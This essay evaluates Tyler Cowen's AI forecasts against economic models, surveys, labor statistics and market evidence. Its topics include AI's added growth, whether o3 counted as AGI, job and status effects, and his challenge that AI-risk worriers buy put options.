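Cowen's number is close to the middle of economists' forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public to forecast growth. The median answer in every group was 2.5% a year, compared with a usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. The experts expected about 4% under rapid AI progress, a scenario economists gave a 14% chance.

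MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares a forecast by Daron Acemoglu with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each task. For example, if AI cut costs by 20% on a quarter of all tasks, total factor productivity would rise by 5%, or about half a percentage point a year over a decade. The two forecasts use different inputs, and one is more than seven times the other.

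Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, built a fuller model of what Jones calls weak links. Production consists of many tasks, every one of them essential. A simple version has two equally important tasks, done in amounts A and B:

Output = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ A + ½ ÷ B)

If A and B are both 1, output is 1. If machines raise A to 100 while the people doing B keep it at 1, output rises only to 1.98, and it stays below 2 however large A becomes. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth doesn't reach 2.5% until 2075, so Cowen's forecast is more optimistic than their cautious case. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

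Weak links limit how much richer AI can make people, but Cowen's forecast depends on how fast the gains arrive. In one of Jones's illustrations, AI replaces all cognitive labor and GDP rises by 19%. That gain would add half a percentage point to yearly growth if spread over 35 years, or about 1.75 points if spread over ten. Jones also expects the limits to loosen eventually. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of the article with that illustration, Jones suggests that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI automates nearly all the weak links. Jones joined Anthropic on leave from Stanford after finishing the article.

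Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI companies to the weak-links assumption. On the optimists' side, a simulation described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* shows that growth can pass 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and argues that Jones assumes automation will come too late.

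Moll and Imas are the most useful comparison because they reject explosive growth for many of Cowen's reasons, yet their baseline for growth is well above his. They ask readers to think first about how much richer people will be in 15 years. Income would double in that time with growth of 4.7% a year and rise tenfold with 16.6%. Cowen's 2.5% would make the economy about 45% larger. They argue that double-digit growth needs fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on the things machines make, and several other conditions to hold at once. They consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and have bet that US growth per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They call 4 to 5% a "more reasonable baseline", but say it is not a forecast.

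The table also includes two early estimates from Cunningham's compendium *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) and Anthropic's three scenarios, as given in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Where a source gives only total growth, the figure is that total minus 2 percentage points.

| Forecast or scenario | AI's addition to growth, percentage points a year |
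|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | under 0.1 (TFP) |
| Anthropic, "modest" | 0.4 |
| Cowen, 2024 to 2026 | 0.5 |
| Median in the 2026 survey | 0.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.7 (TFP) |
| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | 1.5 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 2 to 3 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, May 2023 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | 3.4 |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | 13.4 |

### What the growth figures show so far

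Much of America's recent economic growth came from a surge in investment, particularly in AI infrastructure. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, estimated that spending on data centers and related capital accounted for roughly 90% of growth in the first half of 2025, according to The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. His estimate doesn't measure what companies gained from that spending.

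Investment in data centers raises GDP even if nobody finds a good use for them. If a company spends $100 million on one, including $70 million on imported chips, American GDP rises by $30 million, because imports are not American output. Building an identical center the next year adds nothing to growth, because spending has not increased. An extra half point of growth a year for decades has to come from what people do with the computers.

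Bank of America's economists put AI's current effect at 0.1%, Fortune (2026) reported, though they expect the eventual boom to be ten times larger. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) presents the hopeful view that productivity follows a J-curve, in which firms first spend time and money reorganizing, which holds productivity down, and collect the gains later. At the start, however, a J-curve looks like the path of a technology that does little. Official figures may not quickly show which is happening, because GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting the investment and understate the productivity gains that spread to other firms, according to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026).

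Cowen also attributes the small numbers to leisure that the statistics miss. He told Sana that office workers use AI to finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes and take the saved time as leisure. If those hours still count as work, measured productivity does not rise.

Even if Cowen is right, confirming his forecast from growth figures will take decades. Suppose growth would average 2% without AI, and yearly growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so about two years in three fall within 1.5 points of the average. The average over n years then has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √n, which is its typical distance from the true rate. A common rule is to trust an effect only if it is at least two standard errors in size. An effect of half a point therefore requires a standard error of at most 0.25 points, which takes 36 years of data (1.5 ÷ √36 = 0.25).

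That calculation is generous, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI. Cowen also applied his half point to income per head in 2023 but to the whole economy in 2026, and a change in immigration can move the growth of the whole economy by as much as the effect he predicts. Economists at the New York Fed, writing in Liberty Street Economics (2026), ask whether AI will raise the level of output once or speed up growth permanently. A one-time rise could add half a point to yearly growth for several years and then stop, so Cowen's forecast would appear correct until the rise ended.

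Larger effects take less time to detect. By the same rule, one extra point takes nine years, and the 2 to 3 points in Moll and Imas's baseline take one to three. A few years of growth at 4 or 5% that could not be explained by recovery from a recession would count heavily against Cowen. His forecast that AI would not bring explosive growth has held up so far, but many who predict such growth expect it in the 2030s. It is too early to judge the half-point forecast, and even if growth does settle at 2.5%, the figures could not confirm it until about 2060.

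## Forecasts on AGI, jobs and markets, 2024 to 2026

It will take decades to check Cowen's half-point forecast, but only a few years to begin checking his forecasts about AI's abilities, jobs and share prices. In his 2024 interview with Patel, he said AI had progressed faster than he expected, although he had already been "pretty bullish".

Cowen had written a set of hard economics questions to test GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. Patel thought he had failed every one of them. The questions proved too easy for o1, a newer OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, so Cowen dropped them. He said he "would not be shocked" if a model regularly beat human experts in less than three years, or by late 2027. He compared himself to Kasparov in the first match against the chess computer Deep Blue, which Kasparov won before losing the next one.

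The remark is too vague to score, because people can think something unlikely and still not be shocked by it. Read as a forecast, it looks good with most of a year to go. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that most people had expected slower progress. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. However, people can check answers in mathematics, and Cowen never said who would grade the economists.

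### Whether o3 was AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. When OpenAI released its model o3 on April 16, 2025, Cowen wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" in the Marginal Revolution post *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?*. He told readers to ask o3 lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks with "blah blah blah" and said he knew AGI when he saw it.

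Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*. He complained that Cowen had ignored every existing definition of AGI and never explained why o3 qualified when earlier models had not. Under the classic definition, AGI can do any cognitive task that a person can. Marcus pointed to a test in which o3 solved only about 87% of the addition problems correctly, while ordinary software scores 100%.

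The result was more lopsided on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* put the average person's score at 60%, so o3 was not AGI on the classic definition.

In Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), Cowen conceded that simple questions could trick o3 and said he didn't mind if other people declined to call it AGI. But he insisted that on a vast array of topics it "wipes the floor with the humans". His examples included why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He said that even experts would struggle to match its answers, and that he had talked to the man at the center of the Burliuk market. These questions test expertise better than addition does, but they have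 no answer key, so the result depends on Cowen's own judgment.

Other definitions of AGI lead to different conclusions. New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) mentions a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, preferred the term "Jagged AGI" for a system that is superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that it "isn't crazy" to call o3 AGI, but that doing so reveals more about the term than about o3.

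The AGI label can't be scored, and by July 2026 Cowen himself had doubts about it. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said he was not convinced that AGI was a well-defined concept and described progress as a continuum, which fits poorly with naming a specific day for AGI's arrival.

The April post also forecast that o3 would change little immediately, and this was the better part of the post. Cowen wrote that AGI was "not much of a social event per se" and that people would take a long time to use it properly. This forecast has held up. Eighteen months later, Todd reported that large effects on GDP and employment had still not appeared.

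If o3 was AGI, this also shows that AGI can arrive without much disturbance. Otherwise, the lack of disturbance is no guide to what AGI will do. Blockchain.News' *AGI Debate Rekindled* (2026), an unreliable article that mistakes o3 for the much older GPT-3, reports that Mollick proposed a way to end the tiresome argument over definitions. In March 2026 he suggested that everyone agree in retrospect that Cowen was right about o3, which would also show that AGI alone does not transform society. That conclusion follows only for people who accept that o3 was AGI.

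### Who gains and who loses

In May 2025 Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's CEO, published an essay in The Free Press about how people would cope with machines that outthink them. Weiss (2025), the site's editor, wrote in *Join Bari Weiss, Tyler Cowen, and Avital Balwit to Talk AI* that AI would create "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced".

Balwit and Cowen both wrote about losing standing, which is harder to measure than losing a job. Balwit had prided herself on writing 2,000 words an hour, a skill she called "obsolete" in the excerpts in Marginal Revolution's *How will AI change what it means to be human?* (2025). She still wrote better than the models, but they were far faster, and she expected them to overtake her in quality soon. At home she sometimes took a hard question to Claude, Anthropic's model, instead of to her partner. Cowen, who was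 63 and had tenure, did not fear for his job but worried about "riding off the slow decay of a system that cannot last".

Cowen made the forecast more specific at the New York conference in May 2026. "AI will not bring mass unemployment," he said, as Lichtenberg reported. "But it will change most jobs." He thought the people most at risk were Manhattan lawyers, strategy consultants and finance partners who had spent decades collecting elite credentials. He expected the winners to be people who take the initiative and work out how to use AI, including immigrants and workers in poor countries who never had access to those credentials. He also expected charisma and physical presence to matter more. He said people who lose status suffer more than those who gain it enjoy the change.

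In *Average Is Over* (2013), Cowen predicted that people who worked well with machines would pull ahead of everyone else. He still expects this, but he no longer assumes that successful professionals will be among them.

At DeepMind that July, Cowen described a class of Londoners who went to good schools, followed the rules and now earn £1.5 million to £2 million a year in law, finance or consulting. He guessed that two-thirds of them would be "toast" within 20 to 25 years. He expected "AI maniacs", his admiring term for people absorbed in the technology, to outcompete them. He did not think they would starve, and joked that their American counterparts would become middle managers at energy companies in Houston on $300,000.

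He also expected AI to bring more work at first, because anyone who learns the tools late falls behind, and more leisure eventually. This seems to conflict with his remark to Sana around the same time that office workers were already taking the hours AI saved them as leisure. Some may be doing that while others work harder, but he has not said which group is larger.

### The advice column

Two days after the report of his New York speech, Cowen (2026) turned the forecast into career advice in the Free Press article *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*. He recommended "messy" jobs, a term he took from a forthcoming book by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. Someone in a messy job might settle a dispute between staff one day and run a fundraiser the next. Such work should be hard for AI to take over because nobody can describe it fully in advance.

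Several of his other suggestions follow from the bottlenecks behind the half-point forecast. He recommended biomedical work because somebody must test the drugs AI proposes, explain them to patients and accept legal liability. He said it would not surprise him if health care grew from just under 20% of the US economy to over 30% in several decades. He also recommended hands-on energy jobs because computing needs power.

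Marginal Revolution's *Seven ways to avoid losing your job to AI* (2026) reproduces the two least familiar suggestions, running experiments and gathering data. Corporate records, historical archives and accounts of laboratory procedures have mostly never gone into AI models, and Cowen reasons that better models make such data more valuable. In the DeepMind talk he suggested that gathering data might become the largest sector after health care. He gave no date, and today's statistics don't include such a sector, so nobody can score the forecast until someone defines the sector.

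### Unemployment, young workers and the labor share

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) shows no mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million.

Hiring has nonetheless been weak. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported that employers shed 6,000 jobs in November and added an average of only 71,000 a month over the year. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with net immigration near zero, even 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. But the share of adults with a job, 59.3%, has hardly moved since January, so people giving up the search are not holding the rate down this year.

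Cowen's forecast has held up so far, but the test has been easy. He gave neither a date nor a threshold for mass unemployment, and unemployment in 2026 would be low even in scenarios where it later rises sharply. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy to 2030. Its modest scenario adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment, too little to notice in the monthly figures. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If half of all workers do cognitive work, that alone would put nearly 10% of the workforce out of a job.

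Young workers might show the effects sooner, because firms can stop hiring before they lay anyone off. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones. In his column, Cowen cited but did not name a later study that found remote work mattered more than AI exposure in industries where hiring had slowed.

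The two explanations are hard to separate because a job done entirely at a computer is both easy to do from home and easy to hand to AI. Researchers have to compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much people do from home, and there are few such jobs. Even if remote work explains most of the slowdown, remote jobs may also be the ones AI replaces next. Cowen's advice to show up at the office is sensible under either explanation. The evidence on young workers does not yet clearly support or contradict his forecasts.

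The labor share, the portion of American income that goes to employees as pay and benefits, has been declining for decades.

Labor's share of income can fall without anyone losing a job. If pay starts at half of national income and grows 3% in a year when income grows 4%, its share falls to 49.5%. The decline therefore does not contradict Cowen's forecast about unemployment, but that forecast is narrow, because workers can keep their jobs while owners take more of the gains, as he expected in 2013. The decline began long before ChatGPT, so it does not show that AI is responsible. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labor's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, so a drop of several points in a few years would be much stronger evidence of AI's effect.

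His claims about status are too recent to judge. The 20 to 25 years they cover end between 2046 and 2051, and no official statistic measures status. The real earnings of partners at large law and consulting firms would be a fair substitute, since his own example was a fall in pay.

### What market prices predict

Cowen told Patel that real interest rates and stock prices looked "startlingly normal", so markets were not forecasting very rapid growth. The interest-rate half of this argument rests on a standard formula. The real interest rate is the rate after inflation, and in a simple version:

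Real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + a × expected growth

Here a measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. People who may not live to spend their savings also demand higher rates. Suppose impatience is 1%, a is 1 and there is no risk of extinction. Growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% gives 21%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add 5 percentage points to either rate.

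Ordinary interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth or extinction soon. They offer little evidence for Cowen's forecast of half a point of extra growth, because that would raise the real rate by only half a point in this example, and government borrowing or a change in monetary policy can easily do the same.

By 2026 share prices no longer looked normal. AI-linked companies had gained $27 trillion in value in three years, equal to 36% of the US stock market, according to an article quoted in NextDraft's *The Ante Establishment*. Two Goldman Sachs analysts thought it would take extreme optimism to expect the profits needed to justify those prices. Investors clearly expect AI to make some companies a lot of money. Economic growth could still be modest, because those profits could be taken from rival firms or from workers' share of income.

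In April 2025 Cowen had also predicted that share prices would not move much in response to o3, because rapid AI progress was "already priced in". Any reaction that week would have been hard to spot amid the tariff turmoil. Later events suggest that investors had not fully anticipated AI's progress. Todd notes that forecasters with strong track records expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

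Interest rates are harder to interpret. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes employers facing elevated interest rates and inflation, but real rates may not be high when inflation is also high. Heavy borrowing to build data centers could also raise real rates even if no one expects explosive growth. So although the stock-market half of Cowen's 2024 observation is out of date, his conclusion that markets do not predict an economic explosion may still be right.

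Cowen has since weakened the argument himself by writing in The Free Press in August 2026 that an AI bubble was possible. He added that few people recognize a bubble until it bursts, and that a crash would not stop AI, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash. If share prices can be badly wrong about AI in a bubble, they can also be wrong in the other direction.

### The investment challenge

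In 2026 Cowen asked people worried about AI risk to show him investments based on their fears. The journalist Tom Chivers answered that betting against the market would be a terrible idea because he expected AI to boost the economy enormously. He added that if AI did kill everyone, which he thought unlikely, the winnings would be useless.

Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) that people worried about AI should keep their shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on "out of the money puts". A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If a share index stands at 100, a put at 60 is cheap because it pays only in a crash. If the index then falls to 30, the put pays 30. Cowen argued that most AI disasters would include a period of panic when the owner could cash in the puts. He concluded that people who don't buy them may not, deep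 down, expect things to be so bad.

The inference is too quick. Suppose the put costs $1 a year and pays $30 in a crash. Someone who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over 20 years puts the risk at about 0.5% a year. If a market crash came before half of those catastrophes, the risk would add 0.25% of $30, or 7.5 cents, to the put's expected payoff. The put would then be a good bet only if ordinary crashes contributed at least 92.5 cents. If the same person expected the catastrophe within two years, the risk would add about 75 cents, and the case for buying would be strong. Cowen can fairly answer that people buy insurance at a loss on average because they need the money most in a disaster. Even so, his challenge mainly tests people who expect a catastrophe soon and expect a market crash to come first.

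Matthew Yglesias gave a different answer in September in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026). He reported that the investment advice he got from people worried about AI safety had mostly been to buy. They had told him to buy Nvidia shares, which paid off, and to take a job at Anthropic for the stock, which would have paid off too. They think AI will become transformative and might then kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. The opposite bet is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' portfolios look so much like the optimists'.

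Cowen had already dismissed such purchases as "easy bets" in his August post, since shares tend to earn a normal return even when the buyer's theory is wrong. That is a fair point about Nvidia shares, but not about out-of-the-money call options on index funds, another trade Yglesias mentioned. Those options pay only if the market rises sharply and otherwise expire worthless, so their buyers are risking money on rapid transformation. Buying them doesn't show whether someone also expects a catastrophe.

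Even a well-founded bet on AI can lose money if the timing is wrong. The hedge fund Situational Awareness, run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, borrowed heavily to buy AI infrastructure companies and bet against software firms. Economist Writing Every Day's *What If AI Earnings Fall Far Short of Expectations?* reports that the fund's assets climbed to $45 billion and then shrank to about $10 billion within days in July 2026. With four dollars of positions for every dollar of investors' money, a loss of about a fifth on those positions would be enough to cause that drop. Cowen's puts avoid this danger because a buyer can lose no more than the premium, but the buyer has to keep paying premiums until the crash comes.
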